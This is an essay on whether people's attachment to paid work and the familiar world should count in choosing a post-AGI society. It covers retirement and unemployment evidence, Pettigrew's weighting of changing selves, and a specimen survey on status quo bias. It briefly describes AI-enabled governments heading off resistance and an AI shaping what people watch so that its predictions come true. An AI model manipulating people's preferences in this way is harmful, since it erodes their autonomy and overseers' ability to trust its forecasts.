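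In 2020 a pilot in Marienthal began offering guaranteed jobs to the town's long-term unemployed. EconFIP's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) reviews it together with a German trial of basic income. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, who evaluated the pilot, found that the jobs improved people's wellbeing as well as their finances. People still waiting for a place already felt better. But a job gives someone a respectable position partly because other people have jobs, and it is unclear how much of that benefit would remain if the work existed only to keep people occupied. Gulf governments have come closest to trying this on a large scale. In 2001 most of them employed over 60% of their national workforce. Public employees in Arab countries are happier than private-sector employees, but they also have better pay, more security and lighter workloads.

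### When unemployed people retire

When unemployed people reach retirement age, they become retired, but their days and incomes hardly change. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed such people in Germany and reported in 2014 that their life satisfaction rose when they retired. A wider European study found 23% less depression once people passed the early retirement age, without a significant increase in state payments or social activity.

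Income stayed about the same, so money can't explain the improvement. Most of Jahoda's list can't either, since retirement didn't give these people colleagues or a timetable. The obvious explanation is that people expect a healthy 58-year-old to have a job but not a 68-year-old. However, retirement also ends job applications and rejections, and people may settle into a life more easily when they no longer hope to leave it, as the patients with permanent colostomies did. Either explanation is encouraging about a society without jobs, which would end both the expectation and the search.

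If shame is part of the problem, unemployment should hurt less where more people are unemployed. A British study found that it did hurt less when people's partners or peers in the region were also out of work, even though a weak local economy makes it harder to find a job. In Denmark, however, job loss raised mortality more where local unemployment was high. In Marienthal, almost everyone was unemployed together, and they still became listless. Shared unemployment may relieve the shame, but it still leaves people short of money for food.

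Retirement in general looks much better than unemployment. In large American surveys, over 90% of retirees are satisfied with their lives. One study found that about 70% of retirees felt much the same through the transition, about 25% dipped and recovered, and about 5% steadily improved. It included only people who survived roughly eight years of retirement, which may make the results look too positive. But retirement seems to speed up cognitive decline. Volunteering helps, and older people begin to benefit from as little as an hour a week.

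The 20% to 30% of retirees who feel they were forced out do much worse than other retirees, and Chan and colleagues think choice explains much of the gap between retired and unemployed people. They cite a similar finding that mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job were worse off than mothers who worked out of necessity but wanted to be at home. People in poor health are more likely both to be forced out and to be unhappy, but the gap among retirees remains after researchers adjust for health and income. If the pattern carries over to AI, people like the fifth of Jacobs's workers who refused 120% of their salary would have the most to lose from full automation.

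These groups differ from one another, and from people in a society without jobs, in three ways that seem to matter:

| Group | Enough to live on without a job? | Free to choose whether to work? | Are their peers out of work too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | Yes, if the prize is large | Yes | No |
| People in the OpenResearch trial | Partly, for three years | Yes | No |
| Marienthal in the 1930s | No | No | Yes |
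| Willing retirees | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Unemployed people who reach retirement age | A modest income | Mostly not | Yes |
| Everyone, if machines do nearly all jobs | If the gains are shared | No | Yes |

Unemployed people who reach retirement age come closest to the last row. Their life satisfaction rose, but from the low level unemployment had left it at, so the rise doesn't show that they were as content as people with jobs. Most had also worked for decades, and many people regard retirement as earned. Someone who turned twenty after AGI wouldn't have earned it in that way, nor would the people her age around her, who might never think to ask what she did for a living.

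## Paid work: whether the attachment should count

Grace cooks lunch at a primary school for 40 hours a week. A pollster asks her to assume that machines would do the work well and everyone would have enough money. She answers, "I would rather live in a world where people have jobs." Most Americans in recent polls share her view. Some writers think people hold it only because they have always had to work.

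### A habit left over from scarcity

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) predicted that within a century people in the richer countries would be four to eight times better off, and the struggle for subsistence might be nearly over. But he dreaded the adjustment, arguing that nature and countless generations of habit had fitted people for that struggle and left them bad at enjoying themselves. He saw rich people with no duties or ties as the first to try a life of leisure, and thought most of them had failed disastrously. He expected that everyone would need some work to be content for many ages to come, though a fifteen-hour week should be enough.

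Keynes's evidence is thin. He relies on his impressions of a small class of people who lacked ties as well as jobs, while most retired people, a far larger group, are satisfied with their lives. He also attributes the desire to work to both habit and instinct, which have different implications. If Grace's desire to work is a habit, her grandchildren could grow up without it. If it is an instinct, they will inherit it, and a good society would have to make room for it as it does for the need for company.

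In his 1932 essay *In Praise of Idleness*, Bertrand Russell put more of the blame on rulers. Before industry, a family could produce little more than it needed, and warriors and priests took the surplus. They first took it by force, but later found it cheaper to persuade peasants that hard work was a duty. Russell thought this ethic had outlived the conditions that produced it. In early nineteenth-century England, men ordinarily worked fifteen hours a day, and people who suggested this was rather long were told that work kept adults from drink and children from mischief. Some survey respondents still give a similar reason for preferring guaranteed jobs to a guaranteed income.

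A belief can be true even if it suits rulers, so Russell's history doesn't refute Grace. But we can ask, as Colburn would, which parts of her view she would keep after reading it. She might well stop believing that idleness corrupts people, but she would probably still like feeding children.

Russell himself accepted part of the duty to work. He thought anyone who lives off other people's labour owes something in return, so Grace can fairly complain about healthy people who choose to live off others today. But if machines grew and cooked her dinner, nobody would have laboured for it, and she would owe nobody any work.

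Danaher (2019) goes further in *Automation and Utopia*, arguing that work is bad for most people most of the time in ways they don't always appreciate. His *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, from the same year, makes a more careful case. He argues there that people who sensibly take whatever jobs they can get end up, collectively, with a labour market full of insecurity and surveillance, and that they would flourish more without it. He prefers this argument to telling happy workers that an ideology has fooled them. He adds that people spend so much effort staying employable that they never get the chance to imagine a world without work.

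That last claim comes closest to calling Grace's preference adaptive. It may be true of many people, but it would be more convincing if those who did imagine such a world tended to like it, and most poll respondents don't. The complaints about insecurity and surveillance could be a reason to improve jobs as easily as to abolish them. Danaher accepts this, so he also needs to show that life without work would be better.

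### What a job provides besides money

In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, the philosophers Gheaus and Herzog identify four things people get from work apart from pay. These are excellence (developing a skill and doing something well with it), social contribution (being useful to others), community (doing things with people who are more or less one's equals), and recognition (other people's regard).

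A job can supply any of these goods without the others. A gravedigger makes a contribution but may have no company and get no thanks. Gheaus and Herzog think people look for these goods at work largely because work takes up so much of their time. If people had a basic income or much shorter hours, there would be far less reason to provide the goods through jobs.

None of the four requires a wage, since any good volunteer kitchen can provide them. It is less clear whether they would survive once machines did everything better. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "post-instrumental" world, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom distinguishes this "deep redundancy" from "shallow redundancy", in which machines have merely taken all the jobs. Under deep redundancy even exercise and study are pointless, because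 tiny robots can condition people's bodies while they sleep and AI can edit knowledge into their brains. Grace mainly faces shallow redundancy, which Bostrom considers a fairly superficial problem that a culture could solve by teaching people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation.

Grace could keep most of what she values about excellence. A review of *Deep Utopia* on the blog Astral Codex Ten points out that people climb Everest even though they could hire a helicopter. Danaher thinks craft might even improve without economic pressure, and Grace could spend longer on her pastry if she didn't have to serve lunch at noon. She would lose the kind of excellence that depends on being first, such as making a scientific discovery. The reviewer also worries that there would be little point in holding a weightlifting contest if a computer could predict exactly how much each competitor would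 lift in two years. But this would spoil competitions more than skills, since Grace could enjoy getting better at pastry even if a computer could predict how good she would become.

Automation threatens contribution much more. Grace's lunches matter because the children need them, and if a machine made better ones, the children would be doing her a favour by eating hers. Danaher admits that the automation that frees people from bad jobs would probably also take over scientific discovery and the relief of suffering. According to Hammerton, Bostrom concedes that people in his utopia would not actually produce value, which the philosopher Thaddeus Metz considers necessary for a meaningful life. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good. That might be enough for a meaningful life, but it isn't what Grace wants. *Good Work* argues that many people want to spend some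 of their time actively doing good for others, and criticises Gheaus and Herzog for underrating this.

People could also create needs for one another on purpose. One person might pledge to be sad unless another climbed Everest, so that the climb would make a real difference. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer finds this gimmicky, and it is hard to disagree. Bostrom's better examples are things that only particular people can do, such as honouring a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her. A man in hospital may likewise want a visit from his daughter, even if the machine by his bed is good at conversation. Such cases are common in ordinary life, but nearly all involve people who already care about each other. Grace could still make her nephew's birthday cake, but she would no longer be useful to a school full of other people's children.

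People can have community without wages or superior ability, and workplaces are not ideal for it, because it is hard to feel equal to somebody who can sack you. However, Gheaus and Herzog think that sustained work on a shared project is a distinct experience. An amateur theatre group also has a shared project, though some people may find such a project less absorbing when nobody depends on the result. *Book Review* suggests that politics, which Bostrom barely discusses, could still have a point because people would still disagree about how to live. This would be true only if people also kept the final say.

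Recognition depends mostly on what other people expect. The studies of unemployed people reaching retirement age suggest that if nobody had a job, there would be little shame in not having one. But jobs also give many people recognition. Grace gets some for turning up and being useful, without being exceptional at anything. If people mainly admired each other for music or mountaineering, she might get none.

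Bostrom suggests that intense pleasure and beauty could make up for any loss of meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these gains against that loss, and without that explanation we can't tell Grace she would be better off overall.

### The power to stop work

Grace also wants jobs to continue because they give workers bargaining power, a reason that has little to do with habit. If the school cooks go on strike, children miss lunch and the council has to negotiate. If she lived on an allowance, she would have no work to withhold.

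Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He says that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole. If ordinary people lose that economic leverage, he thinks, the implicit social contract of democracy may stop working. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how this could happen. A government that relied less on people's work and taxes would lose less by taking away their power, and with AI it could also predict and head off resistance. Governments now rely heavily on taxing work. Taxes on employment supplied 67% of US government revenue in 2024 and 46% in the UK, according to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*

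A guaranteed income could replace wages, but somebody would have to keep granting it. Sterri points out in *AI and the Transition Paradox* that workers won many of their rights by threatening to stop production, at a time when governments also needed them as soldiers. The more workers AI replaces, the less power they have to win an income that would let them live well without work.

*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, compares this future with countries that live off oil, and says most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog make a more useful comparison between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had long-serving autocrats and had similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in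 Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. So people whose government doesn't need their taxes can do very well or very badly, depending on who rules them. Eibl and Hertog think rulers like Oman's spend on welfare partly because they fear revolt. AI surveillance could remove that fear.

An optimist could reply that rich democracies already look after people who can't strike. Sterri attributes a version of this view to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who notes that countries spend more on health, education and social insurance as they get richer. Pensioners, for example, receive a great deal of public money without producing anything. But they live among workers who expect to become pensioners themselves, so we can't infer from their treatment what would happen if hardly anyone worked.

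Danaher gives a different reply in *The Case Against Work*, an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, arguing that jobs themselves put people under somebody else's arbitrary power. Some employers search workers' bags or change their shifts at short notice, and one insurance company paid staff a bonus for proving they had slept at least eight hours a night. Low-paid workers who leave one bad employer often have to work for another. A secure income would make it much easier for Grace to leave a bullying boss, but it would not replace the power that workers as a group have over a government.

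The most damaging reply is that Grace's argument supports being needed, and having a job does not guarantee that. Suppose the council kept her on even though a machine could make all the lunches. If she went on strike, no child would go hungry, so her wage would depend on the council's goodwill, as an allowance would. Her argument therefore gives no reason to prefer guaranteed jobs to a guaranteed income once machines can do the work. The council could ban the machines, but then she would depend on it to keep the ban.

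People might also get leverage in other ways. *Position* argues that governments should pass redistributive taxes now, while they still have a reason to. Amodei also supports progressive taxation, and warns billionaires that if they don't back a good version, a mob will design a bad one. This warning gives billionaires a reason to act only while the mob has some power, and Amodei worries that it may lose that power.

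Liu, in *Beyond Redistribution*, objects that a basic income would not change who controls the technology. It might also be small, since a fund proposed by OpenAI's Sam Altman would pay a projected $13,500 a year after ten years. Liu would give workers more say through unions and employee ownership, while *The Blind Spot in AI Distribution Debates* suggests that everyone may need guaranteed access to AI and computing power. A government that nobody could pressure might reverse any of these measures, although seizing shares or computers is probably harder than stopping a payment. Until people have some protection of this kind, Grace has a good reason to want society to keep needing human labour.

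### From 40 hours to none

We can apply the reversal test to Grace's working week by asking whether she would like everyone to work 42 hours, or 38, with her pay held fixed so that she isn't choosing between time and money. If she refuses both, she has to explain why 40 is best, when the fifteen-hour days Russell describes would have added up to 90 hours over a six-day week. Hardly anyone today would want those hours back, though the people who defended them mostly didn't work them, and so may have been protecting their own interests rather than showing status quo bias.

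Grace is more likely to accept a cut to 38 hours, and then to 36. Russell similarly recommended that Russia's government cut hours gradually and let people vote at each stage for more leisure or more goods. Ten cuts of two hours would bring Grace to 20 hours a week, which is Russell's four hours a day over five days and only five hours more than Keynes's fifteen-hour week.

Suppose she stops cutting her hours at about 15 a week, because she thinks she would lose her touch and hardly know her colleagues if she worked less. That is a sensible reason for wanting some regular work, but it can't show that 15 hours is better than 13, and it doesn't justify working 40.

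The last cut, from two hours to none, is as small as the others but ends her job. *Post Work Socialism* (2022) offers a reason to stop before that point. It argues that if some labour is necessary, people can share it out democratically and do it as a freely accepted duty, which makes the work part of their freedom. Keynes also wanted people to share whatever work remained. The argument gives everyone a good reason to do a few hours of unpleasant work that machines can't do, but it would no longer apply if machines could do all the necessary work.

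Bargaining power doesn't depend on hours in the same way. If the school could find nobody else to cover five essential hours a week, Grace would have some bargaining power even if she worked only those five. She would have none, even at 40 hours, if a machine could replace her completely. People could therefore lose their bargaining power before their hours fell.

We can also reverse the status quo. Suppose nobody has had a job for a century, and Grace can decide whether to bring jobs back. She might want to if people had no other leverage over their rulers and there was work that only humans could do. She might open a kitchen for anyone who liked cooking with others. But she seems to have little reason to make people spend 40 hours a week on tasks that machines already did better.

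### The verdict on each check

| Check | Verdict on Grace's claim | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| What she meant | She dislikes the end state itself. Many poll respondents may mean something else. | High for Grace, low for the polls |
| How the preference formed | Scarcity and an old ethic of duty probably shaped it, but there is little sign of sour grapes. | Medium |
| Reversal test | It counts against any special attachment to 40 hours, but not against wanting some work. | High on 40 hours, medium on some work |
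| Good reasons to prefer the present | Being needed gives people power. This supports necessary work, not jobs for their own sake. | Fairly high while people have no other protection |
| People who have stopped working | Many live well without a job, especially if they chose to stop, but none has lived in a society without jobs. | Low |
| Capabilities | People need independence and equal standing, which jobs now help to provide and other arrangements might. | Medium |

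The parts of Grace's attachment to paid work that look most like products of scarcity are the full-time week, the shame of not earning, and the belief that idleness corrupts people. The duty to pay one's way is another, although it is a good duty as long as other people have to do the work.

Her wishes to be useful, to make things with other people, and to avoid living at somebody else's discretion don't look like products of scarcity. She could want these things in a rich society that had never had jobs. Of the three, machines threaten her usefulness most directly, and no income would replace it.

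## Choosing when the choice changes what people will want

Suppose Grace, the school cook who wants to be useful, has a great-niece called Maya, who grows up in a world where machines do nearly all the work. Maya has friends and projects, and finds it odd that anyone would want a school full of strangers to depend on them for lunch. She has read a lot about the old world, and her preference for her own passes the same checks as Grace's preference for hers. Each woman prefers the world that formed her, and neither has made a mistake.

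This problem would remain even if we had corrected every bias. Whether people today keep the familiar world or build a new one, the people who later live in it will probably approve of it, since people adapt to a great deal and have some reason to conserve what they have. Somebody still has to choose, and the choice helps determine who will be around to judge it.

### Asking people who have changed

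Philosophers often discuss this problem using the example of parenthood, as L. A. Paul did in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. Strohmaier and Messerli explain that she calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having it and also changes your core preferences. In decision theory, you normally evaluate an option by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Paul argues that a childless person can't do this when deciding whether to have a child, because she can't know how much she would value being a parent.

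Paul suggests asking instead whether you want to discover what parenthood is like and who you would become. That is a poor way to choose a post-AGI arrangement, because every arrangement, good or bad, would offer something to discover, and people who chose out of curiosity would be committing everyone else to their choice.

A childless person could also ask parents. Strohmaier and Messerli cite research in which about a fifth of parents regretted having children, so someone with no particular reason to think they would be in that fifth can expect not to regret it. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that it can be rational to rely on what parents say. She also considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are glad their own children exist. There is no comparable testimony about life after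 AGI, because nobody has experienced it.

Some choices don't depend on the missing information. In 2018 Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli proposed scoring options on several criteria and leaving blank any score one can't know. Suppose a woman gives 40% of the weight to whether her partner wants a child, 35% to money and 25% to how parenthood would feel. Her partner wants a child, and the two options are equal on money. Having a child then scores at least 0.575 and not having one at most 0.425, however parenthood would feel. Omar could reject AI government without knowing what it would be like, if he cared mostly about who has the final say. Chituc and colleagues objected in 2021 that people may give experience a low weight because it is hard to evaluate, rather than because they think it unimportant.

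### Which preferences should decide?

Even if we could foresee Maya's life perfectly, we would have to decide whether to go by her preferences or by Grace's. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs thinks people should choose by the preferences they have now. This prevents a choice from being justified by the preferences it creates, but it can be hard on the person who lives with the result. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines a pension scheme that offers Erik a free trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety, if he pays an extra £50 this month. He would love the trip now, so if only his present tastes counted, he should pay, even though he probably won't enjoy it at ninety.

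Isaacs's defenders can answer that Erik presumably wants his older self to be happy, so his present preferences take account of his later ones. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that people sometimes disagree with their future selves. For example, a man who admires hard work might save less money so that his older self can't retire and go fishing.

Judging a choice by people's later preferences would protect the would-be fisherman. But Maya and her counterpart in the familiar world would have different later preferences, and the choice between the worlds determines which of them exists. Under this rule, a government could also justify any policy by drugging the next generation into loving it.

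Edna Ullmann-Margalit gave another answer in "Big Decisions", her 2006 paper on choices that change the chooser's values. She proposed asking which person you would prefer to become. Grace might wish she cared less about being needed, much as an addict might wish not to want drugs. Strohmaier and Messerli object that preferences about what to prefer can change too, and Maya may be very glad to have the preferences she has. Ullmann-Margalit also recommended small steps, such as living with someone before marrying, but a couple can't have a child on a trial basis.

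### Being glad afterwards

People often defend a choice by predicting that they will be glad of it. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) recalls deciding whether to work on her paper or go to the cinema. She concluded that she should work because she would be glad the next day that she had. This reasoning seems sensible, but a fourteen-year-old could use it to conclude that she should have a baby now, since she would love the child and be glad it existed. Harman agrees that the girl would be glad, but thinks she should not have a baby now.

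The reasoning seems to assume that if you will reasonably prefer something later, and won't be misinformed at the time, you should prefer it now. Harman thinks this is false, because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom you love. Once the child exists, the mother can reasonably prefer the world with that child in it, even if she admits that things would have gone much better if she had waited. Before she conceives, she doesn't yet love the child, so she doesn't have that reason. If she waited until her twenties, she would be glad to have the child she had then.

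Being glad about a choice afterward can still be evidence that it was the better one. Harman expected to be glad about the paper because working on it was better than going to the cinema. The evidence is much weaker when the gladness comes from love for particular people, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. Maya's gladness could come from both, since she loves friends who would never have existed in the familiar world, and she can't picture herself cooking for a living. But if she is glad because doctors cured her mother of a cancer that is fatal today, she has a reason that we can share now.

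### Weighing both

Pettigrew argues that a person should choose the option with the highest weighted average of the values that her past, present and future selves would assign to it. He treats her as something like a company whose members are those selves. Her present self runs the company for now, but has to act for all of them.

For example, Aneri is choosing between conservation work, which she values at 5, and police work, which she values at 3. Joining the police would make her more conformist, and she would then value police work at 10. Conservation work would leave her values as they are. If her present self has weight *w*, her future self has weight 1 − *w*, and her past selves have none, police work is worth 3*w* + 10(1 − *w*). This is more than the 5 for conservation work when *w* is below 5/7.

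Now take two worlds, with invented ratings. Today's people rate the familiar world 8 and the new one 4. People formed by the familiar world would rate it 7, and people formed by the new world would rate that one 9. If today's people have weight *w* and whoever comes later has the rest, the totals are:

Familiar world: 8*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 + *w*

New world: 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*

The new world scores higher if 9 − 5*w* is greater than 7 + *w*, which is true when *w* is below 1/3. If today's people get half the weight, the familiar world scores 7.5 and the new world 6.5. If they get a quarter, the new world scores 7.75 and the familiar world 7.25.

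This sum leaves out Maya's opinion of the familiar world, and Pettigrew thinks it should. He argues that "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning always makes the wrong comparison, because it relies on how Maya would rank the two worlds. The relevant question is whether she would value her world more than people in the familiar world would value theirs.

He illustrates this with two set menus. The first starts with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. The second starts with a pill that makes you hate both, though chocolate slightly less, and then you get the chocolate. With the first menu you will wish you had the chocolate, and with the second you will be glad you have the chocolate rather than the sorbet, but the first menu is obviously better.

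One of Harman's cases suggests a problem for the sum. Mary has four children and is only just coping. A fifth would make the whole family considerably worse off, but Mary would love the child, and she would be more intensely glad to have had it than she would be to have stopped at four. If attachment can raise ratings like this, the 9 may partly measure how fond people become of their own world, whatever it is like.

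### Putting the ratings on one scale

The sum makes sense only if a 9 means the same thing from everybody. Otherwise, Pettigrew says, it is like averaging temperatures in Celsius from the northern hemisphere with temperatures in Fahrenheit from the southern. If people in the new world were generous raters, their 9 might correspond to only an 8 from today's people, and that would change the result:

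| What the new people's 9 is worth on today's scale | The new world wins if *w* is below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3/7 |
| 9 | 1/3 |
| 8 | 1/5 |
| 7 or less | It never wins |

When a fixed group of people rate two options, one person can add a point to both ratings without changing which option wins. When the choice changes what people will want, an extra point can change which option wins, because the ratings of the people formed by the new world count only toward that world's total. Pettigrew therefore concludes that the rating scales must share a zero point as well as a unit.

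We can't put different people's preferences on a common scale by setting everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. Pettigrew imagines Michael, who keeps dreaming up worse nightmares. Each one would raise the value this scale gives his lemon ice cream, although he enjoys it no more than before. People after AGI may likewise know of delights and horrors that nobody today can imagine.

Pettigrew's method relies on a person comparing her present values with her past ones. After joining the police, Aneri might judge that she values police work more than she used to, and that the increase is as large as the difference in value she once saw between two other outcomes. Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that people remember their past values accurately enough for this. When a society's values change, only people who lived through the change could try to make the comparison, and Maya would be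 too young.

The rating of 9 is also a forecast. If there were a one-in-five chance that people in the new world would rate it 3 instead, their expected rating would be 7.8, and the new world would win only if *w* were below 1/6.

### What AI could add

In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) asks whether AI could help with choices like these, assuming it draws correct conclusions from whatever data exist. One proposed system would use a patient's emails and social media posts to predict which treatment the patient would want. For a decision about parenthood, a similar system might count how many baby videos someone watches. Villiger points out that this count would not show how much that person would value being a parent unless the system also generalises from other people.

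That objection seems to go too far for parenthood, since an accurate forecast would be useful even if it came from other people's experience. It is much more convincing for life after AGI, which no one has experienced. Villiger also considers a digital twin, a language model trained on someone's writing and then altered to simulate her as a parent. Villiger doubts that talking to this imitation of a parent would help her more than talking to a real one.

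Even perfect forecasts would not determine *w*, the weight that future preferences should have against present ones. Villiger argues that AI can't settle this weight because the question is about what we ought to do.

AI could also make its own forecasts come true. Villiger describes how a film recommender can become more accurate either by learning what you like or by showing you the same sort of film until you like it. An AI that predicted a 9 for the new world, and then chose what people there read and watched, could likewise turn out to be right because it had changed what they liked.

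### Who sets the weight in a society

Pettigrew suggests giving a past or future self more weight the more closely it is connected to the present one, through sacrifices, shared memories and beliefs, or shared values. The present self's share of the total weight can therefore differ between futures. If today's people have a weight of 0.3 in both worlds, the new world has the higher total, 7.5 to 7.3. If we raise that weight to 0.4 in the new world, because its people would share fewer values with today's people, its total falls to 7.0, below the other world's 7.3.

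This is reasonable for one person, since she may not want to arrange her life around a future self she would barely recognise. It looks more like giving Maya a smaller vote because she would disagree with us when it is applied between different people.

We could instead give every person equal weight, but then we would have to decide how many generations to count. If all generations are the same size, counting one later generation makes *w* 1/2, and the familiar world wins. Counting two makes *w* 1/3, which is a tie, and counting three makes the new world win. If we counted hundreds, today's people would have almost no say over a world they would have to build and be the first to live in.

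Pettigrew thinks it can be reasonable to give weight to the preferences of the dead as well. In his example, Roshni leans slightly against going to university but knows that her late grandmother, who gave up a great deal to educate her, wanted her to go. It would be sensible for Roshni to let that tip the balance. Similarly, the wishes of people who went to prison for the right to vote might deserve some weight when we decide what to do with it.

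Whoever sets the weight also has an interest in the result. People who want the new world will argue for a weight below 1/3 and their opponents for one above it, so a vote on the weight could easily become a vote on which world to choose. Agreeing on the weight before anyone measured the ratings might help, though most people could probably guess which weight would suit them.

Pettigrew took his method from theories of how groups should decide, so it isn't far-fetched to apply it to a society. But if Aneri joins the police, the same person puts up with the frustrating early months and enjoys the later years, while in a society these would fall to different people. Today's average rating of 4 for the new world could mean that everyone rates it 4, or that 40% of people rate it 10 and 60% rate it 0. The total is the same either way, but in the divided society most people would have to live in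 a world they hated.

A government also couldn't excuse this by pointing to people's approval afterwards. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised the problem in connection with nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. Under one test, a nudge is legitimate if people judge it to be so afterwards. Pettigrew, who has looked for a better test, explains that people may approve only because the nudge changed their values. A referendum held thirty years after a handover to AI would have the same weakness.

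### Choices that need no weight

If today's people prefer the new world, and its inhabitants would value it more than people formed by the familiar world would value theirs, the new world wins whatever the weight. We would still need a common scale to compare the two later groups. We can avoid that too if we ask only how each group would rank the worlds:

| Today's people prefer | People formed by the familiar world would prefer | People formed by the new world would prefer | Result |
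|---|---|---|---|
| New | New | New | Favours the new world |
| Familiar | Familiar | Familiar | Favours the familiar world |
| Either | Familiar | New | Rankings disagree |
| Either | New | Familiar | Rankings disagree |

Grace and Maya fit the third row. Pettigrew gives an example of one person who fits the fourth. If Cheragh writes her novel, her literary standards will rise until the novel no longer meets them, and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will wish she had.

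Harman discusses a similar rule for individuals, that you should do something if you would prefer to have done it whether or not you did. None of her cases refutes the rule, but she isn't sure it is true, because people might have reasonable aversions that make them regret a good choice.

Pettigrew's sum can also favor a world that everyone ranks lower. Suppose today's people rate the new world 6 and the familiar one 5. People formed by the familiar world would rate the new one 9 and their own 8, while people formed by the new world would rate it 3 and the familiar one 2. All three groups prefer the new world. Yet if today's ratings and those of the people each world would form get equal weight, the familiar world scores 6.5 and the new one 4.5.

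Which result to trust depends on why people in the new world give such low ratings. They might have higher standards, as the women in Andhra Pradesh did after the government programme, in which case the agreement seems the better guide. But if they are miserable, and only think they would be more miserable in the familiar world, their misery is a reason against the change, and the sum correctly includes it.

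People will rarely agree like this about a whole post-AGI arrangement, but they may agree about parts of one. Most of the Americans leogao polled wanted to live forever in perfect health and youth, and people who already had such health would probably want to keep it. Grace and Maya could therefore both favour curing the diseases of old age, even if they never agreed about paid work. This helps only if people can have one part without the others. If the cures depended on building a superintelligence that most people oppose, we would again have to choose a weight.

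## Writing survey questions that reveal status quo effects

To weigh Grace's preferences against Maya's, we need to know how strongly people today prefer the familiar world. Just telling people which arrangement already exists can change their survey answers. To measure this effect, a survey designer can give randomly chosen groups the same options with different starting points and compare their answers. Most polls on AI use the present as everyone's starting point, so they can't measure it.

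### Experiments that changed the starting point

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students at Boston University and Harvard imaginary decisions, such as how to divide a safety budget between cars and highways. When 70% of the money already went to cars, 52% of students kept that split. Only 16% chose it when a different split was in place, and 18% chose it in a neutral version with no existing split. Only 28 students answered the neutral version. Xiao and colleagues calculate that the original experiments had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size reported, but they found the effect on this question again in their own larger samples.

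Samuelson and Zeckhauser also estimated a general rule from all their scenarios. If a share *p* of people choose an option in the neutral version, then about

0.17 + 0.83*p* choose it when it is the status quo, and

0.83*p* choose it when something else is.

The gap is 17 percentage points whatever *p* is. If two options would split the vote evenly when neither is the status quo, making one of them the status quo gives it about 59% and the other 41%. The effect was weaker for students with stronger preferences, so we expect it to affect Lena's answer more than Omar's, because she had never thought about AI government.

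People answering on a sliding scale tend to compromise between the status quo and their own preference. Students playing a water commissioner gave a town 153,000 acre-feet on average when the previous commissioner had allowed it 100,000, and 200,000 when the previous commissioner had allowed it 300,000. Their average answer moved by about a quarter of the difference between the previous allocations.

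More recent experiments have found large effects on opinions about public policy. Lang, Weir and Pearson-Merkowitz (2021), in *Status quo bias and public policy*, surveyed 844 Rhode Island residents about a regional carbon programme. Those who thought their state would join were willing to pay $170 for it, while those who thought it already belonged were willing to pay $420. Andersson, Timmons and colleagues (2025), in *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy*, asked 800 adults to rate a town layout that favoured walking and cycling. Almost 25% disliked it as a plan, but under 10% did as an existing layout. This gap was larger than the gap between motorists and non-motorists.

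*Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports the closest experiment to a question about AI government. About 600 Americans read that a college normally used either human officers or an algorithm to screen applicants. They then learned that one of the two had missed 16 of 30 students who went on to fail, and chose which the state should use in future. If we average over which one made the mistakes, 72% chose humans when humans were the convention and 49% when algorithms were. In a second study, about testing loudspeakers for faults, the figures were 71% and 38%.

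Tariq and colleagues say that the new convention completely offset the bias against algorithms in these recommendations. That seems too strong. When humans were the convention and made the mistakes, 55% still recommended them for admissions, but only 19% recommended an algorithm when it was the convention and made the mistakes. People favoured whatever was conventional, but they also favoured humans.

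### A specimen module

The following questions about public administration try to separate those two preferences. Everyone first reads the same introduction:

> Imagine a country about as rich as yours. Its public offices decide who gets benefits, permits and public housing. In some neighbouring countries, human officials have made these decisions for 60 years, and in others, AI systems have made them for just as long. Both kinds of country make equally few mistakes, spend the same amount and let people appeal. Some people prefer officials because voters can hold them to account, while others prefer AI because it treats similar cases alike.

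Each respondent then sees one of three sentences:

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Neutral | "This country is new and has to choose between the two arrangements." |
| Human rule | "In this country, human officials have made these decisions for the past 60 years." |
| AI rule | "In this country, AI systems have made these decisions for the past 60 years." |

The main question is the same for everyone:

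> Both choices would cost the same, and neither would interrupt services. Who should make these decisions from now on: human officials or AI systems? You can also answer "not sure."

Next comes a pair of small steps, based on the reversal test:

> In another country, AI systems make 10 of every 100 such decisions, and officials make the rest. Would it be better, worse or no different if AI made 12? What if it made 8?

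A third of respondents see these numbers, a third see a country where AI makes 30 of every 100 decisions, and a third see one where it makes 50. Every version has two steps up and two steps down.

The last items ask about the respondent's own country:

- **End state:** "Suppose AI systems had made these decisions in your country for 30 years, and worked as well as officials do now. Would life be better, worse or much the same as today?"
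- **Transition:** "Suppose your country switched to AI over the next five years. How worried would you be about those five years, leaving aside how things ended up?"
- **Trust:** "How far would you trust the people who built and controlled these systems to keep them working as described?"

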